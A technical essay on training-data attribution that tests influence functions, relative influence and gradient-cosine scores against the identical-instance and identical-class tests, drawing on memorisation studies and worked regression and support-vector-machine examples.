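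Changing the weight of $z_i$ by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $-\epsilon H^{-1} g(z_i)$ and the test loss by about $-\epsilon\, g(z_t)^\top H^{-1} g(z_i)$. If the parameters may move by at most $\delta$, then $\epsilon$ can be at most $\delta / \lVert H^{-1} g(z_i)\rVert$ in size. Putting this largest $\epsilon$ into the expression for the test loss, and dropping $\delta$ because it is the same for every example, gives the first version of the score:

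$$\theta\text{-relative influence} = \frac{g(z_t)^\top H^{-1} g(z_i)}{\lVert H^{-1} g(z_i)\rVert}.$$

The second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the movement of its parameters. (Its derivation uses $F$ rather than $H$, but the two approximately agree for a model that fits its data well.) The result is

$$\ell\text{-relative influence} = \frac{g(z_t)^\top H^{-1} g(z_i)}{\sqrt{g(z_i)^\top H^{-1} g(z_i)}},$$

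where the number under the root is the example's self-influence, its score when it serves as its own test point.

Both versions are cosines, apart from a factor that depends only on the test point. The $\ell$-version, which is the relative influence function that Hanawa and colleagues tested, compares $H^{-1/2} g(z_i)$ with $H^{-1/2} g(z_t)$. The $\theta$-version compares the test gradient $g(z_t)$ with a parameter shift, $H^{-1} g(z_i)$, and these can point in different directions even when $z_i$ is a copy of $z_t$. Suppose $H$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 10, the test point and its copy have the gradient $(1, 1)$, and another training example has the gradient $(1, 10)$.

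| Score | Copy | Other example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function (without the factor $1/n$) | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| $\theta$-relative influence | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| $\ell$-relative influence | 1.05 | 0.60 |

Only the $\ell$-version ranks the copy first. Someone using the instance test could therefore reject the $\theta$-version and accept the $\ell$-version, although both come from the same argument and Barshan and colleagues found that they return similar-looking examples.

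Both versions worked as designed. Barshan and colleagues took 10,000 test images for each of two models, collected the top-ranked training example for each image, and counted the distinct examples. They also recorded the probability the model gave to those examples.

| Model | Score | Different top examples | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Influence function | 2,704 | 0.17 |
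| | $\theta$-relative | 8,582 | 0.93 |
| | $\ell$-relative | 8,776 | 0.94 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR10 | Influence function | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| | $\theta$-relative | 8,264 | 0.92 |
| | $\ell$-relative | 8,336 | 0.93 |

An average probability of 0.17 means that the model misclassifies most of the influence function's top examples on MNIST, as expected from the formula for the gradient's length. On the CIFAR10 network, the top examples by relative influence overlapped with the nearest neighbours in pixel distance by less than 6%, so relative influence does more than find images that look alike.

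Barshan and colleagues also trained a network to guess the language of a surname, and it correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The influence function returned names such as Tokovoi and Nasikan, all of which the network had mistaken for Japanese. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov", which explain the classification better to a user. But every name on both lists is labelled Russian, so both lists pass the class test, and the test fails to detect the fault that relative influence was built to correct.

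In an appendix, Hanawa and colleagues repair the dot-product scores more generally. They keep the vectors $\phi(z)$ and replace the dot product with a cosine or a negative squared distance. The cosine ignores length altogether. The distance penalises it, as expanding the square shows:

$$-\lVert\phi(z_i) - \phi(z_t)\rVert^2 = 2\,\phi(z_i)^\top\phi(z_t) - \lVert\phi(z_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert\phi(z_t)\rVert^2.$$

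In the earlier example, $(2, 5)$ now scores −26 and the copy scores 0. All the repaired scores passed the instance test at every test point. The next table gives success rates on the class test for the original dot product, the distance and the cosine, in that order.

| Dataset and model | Influence function | Fisher kernel | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.09 / 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.77 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.94 / 0.99 |
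| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.26 / 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional network | 0.10 / 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| CIFAR10, logistic regression | 0.09 / 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.98 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| TREC, recurrent network | 0.29 / 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.28 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| TREC, logistic regression | 0.86 / 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.24 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

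Most of the failures disappear when the score ignores vector length. On the AGNews network, for example, the influence function's top training example for the world-news headline "kerry widens lead in california, poll finds" was a sports item about a Greek judo athlete. The cosine version of the influence function returned a world-news item about Yasser Arafat's medical records, which has the right class but an unrelated subject. Grad-Cos returned an item about another poll on Bush and Kerry.

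Distance does a little worse than cosine overall, and the gap widens when all ten top examples must have the right class. Under that requirement, distance between gradients scored 0.57 on the MNIST network, and Grad-Cos scored 0.95. One plausible cause is that the gradients of all well-learned examples are close to zero, and therefore close to one another whatever their class, so the classes can be distinguished only by the gradients' directions.

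The influence function on CIFAR10 is an exception, since removing length hardly helped it. The logistic regression result is particularly odd, because for that model the Hessian should equal the Fisher information matrix, at least as Barshan and colleagues define it. The second derivatives of the loss do not depend on the label. They also report that the two matrices lead to similar examples in practice. Yet the cosine scored 0.13 with one matrix and 0.99 with the other. The gap probably comes from how Hanawa and colleagues estimated or damped the matrices, so the low score is weak evidence against relative influence itself.

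### Passes that come with the formula

Passing the instance test is informative only for a score that could have failed it. Distance and cosine scores always pass, whatever $\phi$ is, as long as they use the same $\phi$ for both examples. Here $\phi$ can return the raw pixels, with no model involved, or the output of a layer in an untrained network. A program that gives identical files a score of 1 and all others 0 would also pass.

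The class test looks safer from this problem, since most distances and cosines can fail it. Grad-Cos, the clear winner, has less room to fail than the others. In logistic regression each gradient is a residual times an input, so the dot product of two gradients is $(r_i^\top r_t)(x_i^\top x_t)$. The lengths multiply in the same way, which leaves

$$\text{Grad-Cos}(z_i, z_t) = \cos(r_i, r_t)\,\cos(x_i, x_t).$$

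Hanawa and colleagues derive this product and credit its first factor with Grad-Cos's success on the class test.

With two classes, the first factor depends only on the labels. If the model gives an example's label the probability $p$, the residual is $-(1-p)$ for that class and $+(1-p)$ for the other. Any two residuals therefore point in the same or opposite directions, so their cosine is +1 if the labels agree and −1 if they differ. When the features are never negative, as with pixel brightness or word counts, the second factor is never negative either. Every example of the predicted class that shares a feature with the test point then scores above zero, and no example of the other class does. A pass is therefore guaranteed before the model is trained. Grad-Dot is also guaranteed to pass, because multiplying by positive lengths doesn't change a sign.

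In a two-class logistic regression, the trained model affects the Grad-Cos ranking only through the class it predicts. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how similar the inputs are.

With three or more classes, Hanawa and colleagues argue that same-class examples have a better chance of scoring high because the residual cosine is never negative for them but can be negative for examples of other classes. We can make a sharper statement by writing each residual, up to a positive factor, as $-e_y + u$, where $u$ contains the model's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to add up to 1. The length of $u$ is at most 1.

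- If the two labels agree, the dot product is $1 + u_i^\top u_t$, which is at least 1. Each residual has length $\sqrt{1 + \lVert u\rVert^2}$, at most $\sqrt 2$, so the cosine is at least 1/2.
- If the labels differ, the entries for the two labels add nothing positive, so the dot product is at most $\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_t\rVert$ and the cosine is at most 1/2.

The cosine could equal 1/2 only if the model put all the remaining probability on a single wrong class, but the usual softmax function gives every class a nonzero probability. So the residual cosine ranks every example of the predicted class above every example of any other class, and would pass the class test at every test point on its own. The proof uses only the model's output probabilities, so it also applies to deep networks.

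Full Grad-Cos can still rank an example of the wrong class first. Suppose a model gives a test image 60% for "cat" and 40% for "truck", and gives a training image of a dog 80% for "truck" and 20% for "dog". Both gradients push the score for "truck" down, and their residual cosine is 0.5. A training image of a cat that the model rates 90% "cat" and 10% "dog" also has a residual cosine of 0.5 with the test image, so the second factor, the resemblance between inputs, decides which training image ranks higher. In logistic regression with non-negative features, an example of the wrong class can come first only if its input resembles the test input more closely than every training example of the predicted class does.

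The simplest score that exploits the class test gives 1 to any training example whose label is the predicted class and 0 to all others. It passes the test perfectly, and the top-10 version too. But it gives no reason to show a user one cat rather than another, since it doesn't use the inputs. It would even pass the randomisation test. With ten equally common classes, its rankings for a trained model and a random model have a correlation of 1 when both models predict the same class, which happens a tenth of the time by chance, and −1/9 otherwise, so the average correlation is zero.

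Only the subclass test exposes the residual cosine's weakness. Hanawa and colleagues found that residual cosine alone did about as well as chance on that test. This result is inevitable because merging the classes into two gives every training example in the predicted half a residual cosine of +1, so they all tie. The residual cosine therefore contributes nothing to Grad-Cos's ability to distinguish subclasses within the same half. In logistic regression, that ability comes entirely from comparing raw inputs, and the success rates support this. Raw-input cosine found the right subclass 31% of the time on CIFAR10 and 81% on TREC, while Grad-Cos, which also rules out the wrong half, reached 39% and 87%.

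For deep networks, the factorisation is exact if the score uses only the last layer's gradients, with the last hidden layer's features in place of the raw input. Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed their BERT scores this way, so an exact copy of a misclassified film review would get a Grad-Cos of −1, the lowest possible, if the copy were labelled with the predicted class.

When the gradients of all layers count, the single product becomes a mixture of terms from different layers, and the same guarantee no longer follows. Hanawa and colleagues compared Grad-Cos with the residual cosine on the CIFAR10 convolutional network, pairing each test image with one training image of the same class and one of a different class. They conclude that the residual part is essential there too, and conjecture that the rest of the gradient enables Grad-Cos to pass the other tests. This evidence suggests that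 its near-perfect class-test rates come largely from how the score uses labels, and that the subclass rates better indicate what else it picks up.

### An artefact or a real effect

Hanawa and colleagues treat long vectors as a defect to normalise away. Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that another training example can matter more to a prediction than a copy of the test point does. If they are right, some examples with long vectors rightly rank above the copy, and dividing by length discards information about the effect the score was meant to estimate.

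Grad-Dot describes the effect of a small training step, not a deletion, so its result is not an artefact. A step on the example with the long gradient would lower the test loss more than a step on the copy at the same learning rate.

The influence function is meant to estimate the effect of deletion, but it is least reliable for long vectors. It extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in an example's weight, and the extrapolation becomes less reliable the further the parameters would have to move. In neural networks, the scores can also be sensitive to the damping constant. Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly for small convolutional networks and still found that slight changes to the constant changed the scores a lot. An example's extreme score could therefore result from the choice of constant.

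In logistic regression, however, at least some of the large effects are real. Barshan and colleagues picked 100 MNIST test images, removed the top-ranked training example for each, and retrained with the same random seed. The table gives averages with standard errors. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in loss over the training set.

| How they chose the removed example | Change in test loss | Movement of parameters | Change across training set |
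|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.092 |
| $\theta$-relative influence | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.080 ± 0.033 |
| $\ell$-relative influence | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.068 ± 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.044 ± 0.024 |

The examples ranked highest by the influence function moved the model about ten times as far as those ranked highest by the other methods, so they were not artefacts of the estimate. But their effect on the test image was only slightly larger than that of the examples ranked highest by relative influence, and the gap is smaller than the standard errors. All the methods were run on the same 100 images, so image-by-image differences would have been more informative than separate averages. The influence function seems to rank these examples first because they have some effect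 on nearly every prediction, rather than an exceptional effect on this one.

Whether that counts against them depends on the user. Barshan and colleagues decline to rank the two approaches in general. They suggest that a data scientist who suspects faulty training data may want to see both lists, and they leave which examples users find more convincing to a large user study, which they did not run.

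## When a training copy is not its own strongest influence

An attribution score fails the identical-instance test whenever it ranks another training example above a copy of the test point. Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that this ranking can be correct. In their view, the test is valid only if the model memorises every training example. A neural network's fixed set of parameters limits its memory, so it relies on the most informative patterns in the data.

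Suppose a network learned to recognise cats from a thousand photographs, one of which shows an ordinary tabby. Deleting the tabby would change very little, because the network would learn the same thing from hundreds of similar photographs. Deleting an unusual cat that looks rather like a dog could change more. Few other photographs lie near the boundary between cats and dogs, so deleting this one can move the boundary and change the network's confidence about every cat, including the tabby. A score that measured the effect of deletion perfectly would then rank the unusual cat first for the tabby's own photograph, and would fail the identical-instance test. Karthikeyan and Søgaard compare such examples to the support vectors of a support vector machine.

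Karthikeyan and Søgaard's evidence is a drawing of a decision boundary, with a green triangle well inside its class and a green plus sign that helps determine where the boundary lies. Removing the triangle hardly moves the boundary, but removing the plus sign moves it a lot, so removing the plus sign can change the loss on the triangle more than removing the triangle itself. The drawing does not come from a trained model, and they do not measure how often real models behave this way. They computed leave-one-out effects for small convolutional networks, but on 200 held-out images, which have no copies in the training set to rank.

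A single counterexample refutes a definition that must hold for every correctly predicted training example, but it doesn't show that the test misleads often, and the pass mark that Hanawa and colleagues set in June 2020 required success at only half of the test points. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also cite the ICLR paper for the instance test, although the test's proposers had already dropped it from that version. The objection still matters because Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the same idea in 2021.

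### A line through three points

Linear regression makes the objection exact, because a formula gives the result of every retraining. Least squares chooses the parameters with the smallest sum of squared residuals, and each prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\hat y_t = \sum_i h_{ti}\, y_i, \qquad h_{ti} = x_t^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i,$$

where $X$ is the matrix with one training input per row. The weight $h_{ti}$ is the amount by which the prediction at $x_t$ rises when the label of example $i$ rises by 1. Statisticians call the table of these weights the hat matrix, because it turns the labels $y$ into the predictions $\hat y$. The residual of example $i$ is its label minus its prediction, $e_i = y_i - \hat y_i$.

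Let $\hat y_i^{(-i)}$ be the prediction at $x_i$ of a model trained without example $i$. Instead of deleting the example, we can change its label to exactly that value. The example then lies on the line that fits the other data best, so it adds nothing to the sum of squares, and the line stays where deletion would have put it. Deleting the example therefore has the same effect as lowering its label by $d = y_i - \hat y_i^{(-i)}$, which lowers the prediction at $x_t$ by $h_{ti}\, d$. At $x_i$ itself this gives $d = e_i + h_{ii}\, d$, so $d = e_i / (1 - h_{ii})$, and

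$$\hat y_t - \hat y_t^{(-i)} = \frac{h_{ti}\, e_i}{1 - h_{ii}}.$$

The weight $h_{ii}$ is the example's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1. With a leverage of 1, the model fits the example whatever its label, so it has memorised it. The leverages of all the training examples add up to the number of parameters (as long as no parameter is redundant), which gives "limited memory" a precise meaning for linear models. A model with 100 parameters and 10,000 training examples has an average leverage of 0.01 and can fully memorise at most 100 examples.

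A line through the origin fitted to three training points, A = (1, 1.1), B = (2, 2) and C = (5, 6), has slope $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2 = 35.1/30 = 1.17$, and $h_{ti} = x_t x_i / 30$. Regression has no predicted class, so each point keeps its own label when used as the test point, as a correctly classified example does. The table gives the effect of removing each point.

| Point removed | Leverage | New slope | Change in prediction at A | Change in squared loss at A | At B | At C |
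|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 1.172 | +0.0024 | +0.0003 | +0.0033 | −0.0035 |
| B | 0.13 | 1.196 | +0.0262 | +0.0043 | +0.0383 | −0.0221 |
| C | 0.83 | 1.020 | −0.1500 | +0.0015 | −0.1140 | +0.7875 |

Removing A changes the prediction at A by 0.0024, while removing C changes it by 0.15, about 60 times as much. Removing B raises the squared loss at A about 13 times as much as removing A does. By both measures, A has less influence on its own prediction than B or C does.

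Under squared loss, an example is never its own opponent, because removing it can never lower its own loss. Removing example $i$ changes the residual at $x_t$ from $e_t$ to $e_t + h_{ti} e_i/(1 - h_{ii})$. When $t = i$, this simplifies to $e_i/(1 - h_{ii})$, which is at least as large in magnitude as $e_i$. However, another example can still be a stronger proponent.

B and C, however, are each their own strongest influence by signed change in loss. The exact leave-one-out effect therefore succeeds at two of the three points, which would be enough to meet the June 2020 pass mark. B has a leverage of only 0.13, so an example can be its own strongest influence without the model having memorised it. The condition that Karthikeyan and Søgaard state is therefore too strict.

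The influence function also fails the test at A. For squared loss, it estimates the effect of removing example $i$ as $2 h_{ti} e_i e_t$. At A, the estimates are 0.0003 for A itself, 0.0032 for B and −0.0035 for C. The influence function correctly ranks B as the strongest proponent, in agreement with retraining. Its estimate for C has the wrong sign because removing C moves the prediction from 1.17 past the label of 1.1 to 1.02, and a first-order estimate can't account for overshooting. An instance test at A would count the correct ranking of B as a failure and would not detect the error for C.

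### Which examples a network memorises

How many of a deep network's training examples are like A, and how many are like C, is a question for experiments. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation score of a training example as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\hat y_i = y_i \text{ after training with } z_i] - \Pr[\hat y_i = y_i \text{ after training without } z_i],$$

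where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. This is the example's self-influence, with the chance of a correct prediction as the measure instead of the loss. A score near 1 means that the network gets the example right only if it has trained on it.

A model can store an example without memorising it in Feldman and Zhang's sense. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar stored example, stores its whole training set. An ordinary cat surrounded by other cats still has a memorisation score of 0, because after its deletion the next neighbour is also a cat. The limited-memory argument only works with this sense of memorisation, since storing an example doesn't make a prediction depend on it.

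Measuring these scores directly on 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, because the network must be retrained many times without each example to average out the randomness. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks trained on it with the rest. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 on ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection).

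On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 had scores above 0.25. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the images in a class vary less and each class has many examples. Examples with scores near 0 were typical of their class, and those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard are therefore right that networks do not memorise every training example, since about two thirds of each photograph collection fell below these thresholds. But the remaining third is too large to fit their claim that networks rely only on the most informative patterns.

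Feldman and Zhang explain this by the long tail of rare cases in natural data. If a training set has only one photograph of an unusual kind of bee, the network has to memorise that photograph to recognise similar bees. It can't distinguish such a photograph from a mislabelled one during training, so it memorises both. The removal experiments support this explanation, since removing the memorised 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random 32%.

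Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which a memorised training example raised the chance of a correct prediction on a test example of the same class by at least 0.15. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which had only one training example with an effect that large. Removing the training examples in these pairs cut accuracy on the 888 images from 72% to 45%. Where the effect exceeded 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same set of photographs. The idea behind the instance test, that the closest match matters most, therefore holds up well for rare images.

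The test is sound for examples with memorisation scores near 1. No deletion can change the chance of a correct prediction by more than 1, so no other example can have a much larger effect on the prediction than the example itself. The clearest case is a photograph of a lorry that the training set labels "bee" and the trained network classifies as a bee. Little else in the data could have led to that answer. The condition on correct predictions doesn't exclude this photograph, because the prediction matches the stored label. A score meant to measure the effect of deletion should therefore rank this photograph first.

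For examples with memorisation scores near 0, the effects being ranked are often all tiny. Feldman and Zhang's error bound for their estimates comes to about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for ImageNet, so even thousands of training runs can't reliably order influences of 0.01 and 0.02. Leave-one-out effects on the loss also vary considerably between random seeds. A failure on a typical cat image is therefore very weak evidence against an attribution score.

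A developer who wants to use the test only where it is sound must first find the memorised examples. *Z0-Inf* (Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar, 2025) proposes a proxy for self-influence that takes little compute, the variance of an example's loss across the checkpoints of a training run. It reports that, on fine-tuned language models, its estimates agree with Feldman and Zhang's retraining method better than TracIn's do. Choosing test points with this proxy would avoid thousands of training runs, but the proxy's accuracy would then limit the test's reliability.

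Scores restricted to the last layer can miss memorisation in earlier layers. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its last-layer features, and retrained only a linear classifier on random subsets. Only 38 examples then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the features, which stay the same when an example is left out of the classifier's training. If BERT behaves like the CIFAR-100 network, even an exact version of the last-layer scores that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used might often fail to rank the copy first.

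### Is memory really the limit?

A network can fail to memorise an example for reasons other than limited capacity. One way to measure capacity is to train models on random labels, which they can learn only by memorising. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) did this with six sizes of transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and found a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter.

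A label with ten equally likely classes carries about 3.3 bits, so the labels of the 5,000 CIFAR10 images that Hanawa and colleagues used take about 16,600 bits to store. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the 2.2 million parameters of MobileNetV2 could hold roughly 100 times that. The rate may be different for image networks, but probably not by a factor of 100, so MobileNetV2 could have memorised every label. If it did not memorise the label of a typical cat image, the likelier reason is that the other cat images were enough to classify it.

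The argument is therefore stronger if it starts from shared patterns instead of limited memory. An example that others can replace will have little effect on its own prediction, whatever the network's capacity. The argument then also covers large networks that fit their training data perfectly, where limited memory would be a poor explanation.

Large language models are different, because their training data far exceeds their capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-family models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the training set grew, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised less about specific examples as they began to generalise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, which is less than 0.06 bits per token if it trains on 500 billion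 tokens.

### Examples that can replace each other

Karthikeyan and Søgaard use another drawing to show that an example's influence depends on the rest of the data. It has two green triangles close together and two red ones. Removing one triangle from either pair leaves the decision boundary almost where it was, but removing both triangles in a pair changes it completely. Deleting the triangles one at a time would suggest that they have no influence, a conclusion Karthikeyan and Søgaard call misleading.

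In the regression example, when the training set contains two copies of C, the line predicts 5.92 at $x = 5$. Removing one copy lowers the prediction by 0.07, to 5.85. Removing both lowers it by 0.82, about twelve times as much, to 5.10.

When the training set contains exact duplicates, the instance test has no single right answer, because all the copies have the same effect. TracIn's idealised version can still score them differently, since it gives more credit to a copy the model sees earlier, when the loss has further to fall. That credit reflects the order of the training data more than any difference between the copies.

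In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how near-duplicates affect influence in a language model. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on question-answer pairs. The data included 1,000 unique pairs and 100 groups of five near-duplicates. Each group contained one pair with the original answer and four with one token of the answer replaced at random. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of these 1,500 pairs, and calculated the influence of every pair on itself and on every other pair as a difference in average loss.

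| | Unique pairs | Pairs with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Overlap between generated and true answer (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

The drop in self-influence follows from the design. In 15 of 16 cases, a model trained without a given pair had still trained on at least one of its four near-duplicates, so it had usually learned most of the answer.

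These results are the closest to a direct check of the instance test against retraining, and they support it for unique pairs. Self-influence tended to be the largest value, and the strongest influence was on average nine times the second strongest. Meeus and colleagues also plotted a pair with four near-duplicates, where self-influence was still the largest but only slightly larger than the influence of the near-duplicates. However, training a large model for three passes over a small data set favours memorisation. Meeus and colleagues also do not report how often another training pair influenced a pair's answer more than the pair itself did.

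Meeus and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 image networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. One photograph had a self-influence of 0.6680, while a near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681. Retraining itself fails the instance test on this photograph by the test's definition, although a gap of 0.0001 is too small to mean anything. They found this case by searching photographs with above-median self-influence for ones on which another photograph had nearly as much influence. The limited-memory argument is mainly about photographs below the median, so the search provides little evidence about them.

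The same pattern appears in more varied text. Of the 2.01 million training texts in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), about 38,000 had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, texts with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorisation scores, with a correlation of −0.39.

A model can reproduce a text even when the text's self-influence is low. In the fine-tuning experiment, pairs with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique pairs, but the model's answers on those pairs overlapped with the true ones five times as much. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model misnamed the fish wholesaler who invented it but repeated most of the rest of the answer word for word.

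Repetition has a similar effect on language models trained from scratch. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. They chose at random how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so models trained on 100 billion tokens were better at remembering a text they had seen once than models trained on 500 billion. The models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

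According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, Huang and colleagues found that models need substantial repetition to memorise text verbatim. Texts that seem to have been memorised after a single exposure often follow a template, so a model can reconstruct them from similar texts.

Both rare and frequent texts can therefore fail to be their own strongest influence. A text that appears once in a huge corpus may barely affect the model. A text that appears 256 times clearly affects it, but removing any one copy changes little because 255 others remain. As the number of copies grows, verbatim recall rises and self-influence falls, so knowing that the model has memorised a text is not enough to predict how the instance test should come out.

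### Should an explanation return the copy anyway?

For explanations that cite similar cases, Hanawa and colleagues reply that someone who asks for the most similar case in the training data should get an identical one if it exists, whatever would happen if the model had trained without it. In the regression example, A is the best precedent for a prediction at A even though it has the least influence there. A user who knew that A was in the training data would find it odd to see B instead.

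This reply is right about what such an explanation should return, but it makes the instance test almost useless for choosing between similarity scores, because distances and cosines always give the copy the top score. It also gives no reason to reject a leave-one-out estimate that ranks B first.

Showing the copy can also mislead the user about why the model answered as it did. If an explanation for the label "cat" is the same photograph from the training set, the user is likely to conclude that the model recognised the photograph. That may well be true if the cat is unusual, but if it is typical, the network would probably have given the same answer without training on that photograph. A memorisation score next to the photograph would help the user tell the two cases apart.

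For questions about privacy or copyright, finding the copy may matter more than measuring its effect. If a text appears many times in the training data with small changes, its owner wants to know whether the model can reproduce it. A list of the versions would help answer that, while the tiny effect of deleting one of them would be falsely reassuring.

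## Support vectors and evidence from the other class

The support vectors in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's comparison come from a support vector machine, a classifier in which a few training examples determine the boundary and the rest have no effect on it. This classifier is useful for checking the case against the identical-instance test because the effect of deleting any training example can be calculated exactly. It also provides a case against the identical-class test, since a boundary between two classes depends on examples from both.

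### The maximum-margin classifier

Suppose two classes are labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A linear classifier computes a score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and predicts the class from its sign. If one straight boundary separates the training examples, many others usually do too. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, choose the boundary with the largest margin, which is the width of the empty strip between the two classes.

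Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so the scale can be set by giving the examples nearest to the boundary scores of exactly $+1$ and $-1$. These examples then lie at a distance of $1/\lVert w\rVert$ from the boundary, as Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, explains, and the strip is $2/\lVert w\rVert$ wide. Making it as wide as possible means solving

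$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

The solution is a weighted sum of training inputs, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is zero for every example beyond the edges of the strip, where $y_i f(x_i) > 1$.

Removing such an example leaves the classifier unchanged. Suppose instead that its removal allowed a new solution with a shorter $w$. A small enough step from the old solution towards the new one would already shorten $w$. It would keep the remaining examples outside the strip, because both solutions do, and the removed example too, because that example started strictly outside the strip. The old solution would then not have been the best one for the full data, which is a contradiction.

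An example on the edge of the strip can be dispensable too. If two identical examples lie there and one is deleted, the other still holds the edge in place. Cortes and Vapnik call every example on an edge a support vector, whereas Burges also requires that removing the example would change the solution. The narrower definition is more useful for attribution.

When no straight boundary separates the classes, training allows violations and penalises them with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero for any example on or beyond its class's edge of the strip. Examples inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary then also become support vectors. Lee (2020), in *Assessment of Case Influence in Support Vector Machine*, notes that deleting an example with zero weight still leaves the classifier unchanged, and proves that giving an example more weight in training never lowers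 its own $y f(x)$. An example therefore can't be its own opponent, as with squared loss in linear regression.

The number of support vectors limits how often exact leave-one-out effects can pass the identical-instance test. An example that isn't a support vector has no effect on its own prediction, so it can at best tie for first place. Cortes and Vapnik report that support vectors can make up as little as 3% of the training examples on a real problem. Exact leave-one-out effects would then pass the test for at most about 3% of training examples, leaving ties aside.

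The same fact limits memorisation. When a classifier separates its training data, leaving out an example that isn't a support vector doesn't change how that example is classified. So the share of examples misclassified when left out can't exceed the share of support vectors, a bound that appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM*.

But the share of support vectors can be much higher than 3%. Lee used 200 images of the digits 3 and 8, with 10% of the labels flipped. Lee's plots show an influence curve for a little over half of the images with a linear support vector machine, and for all 200 with logistic regression, whose loss never reaches zero.

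### Five points on a line

The triangle and the plus sign in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's drawing belong to the same class, so the drawing is not relevant to the identical-class test. A smaller example, with one number as input, can address both the identical-instance and identical-class tests.

The negative training examples lie at −9 and −1, and the positive ones at 1, 2 and 4. The widest strip separating the two classes runs from −1 to 1, so the boundary is at 0 and the classifier is $f(x) = x$. The test point is a copy of the example at 4, and its score is 4.

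Without the example at −1, the nearest negative example is at −9. The strip then runs from −9 to 1, the boundary moves to −4, and each edge is 5 away from it. The new classifier is $f(x) = (x + 4)/5$, which gives the test point a score of 1.6. The other deletions work the same way.

| Example removed | Class | New boundary | Half the strip's width | Score at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 1 | 4 |
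| 4 | Positive | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Positive | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | Positive | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| −1 | Negative | −4 | 5 | 1.6 |
| −9 | Negative | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Deleting the training copy of the test point changes nothing. Deleting −1, which belongs to the other class, lowers the score the most. An attribution method that reported these effects perfectly would fail both tests for this test point. The failure can't come from a bad approximation or from random seeds, because the table shows exact retraining results and training has only one possible outcome.

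One test point doesn't show how often this happens. The next table uses each training example in turn as the test point and ranks deletions by how much they lower $y f(x)$, the score in favour of the correct class.

| Test point | Strongest influence | Change in $y f(x)$ | Instance test | Class test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | −1 | 9 to 1 | Fails | Passes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 to −0.6 | Passes | Passes |
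| 1 | 1 | 1 to 0.33 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 | Fails | Passes |
| 4 | −1 | 4 to 1.6 | Fails | Fails |

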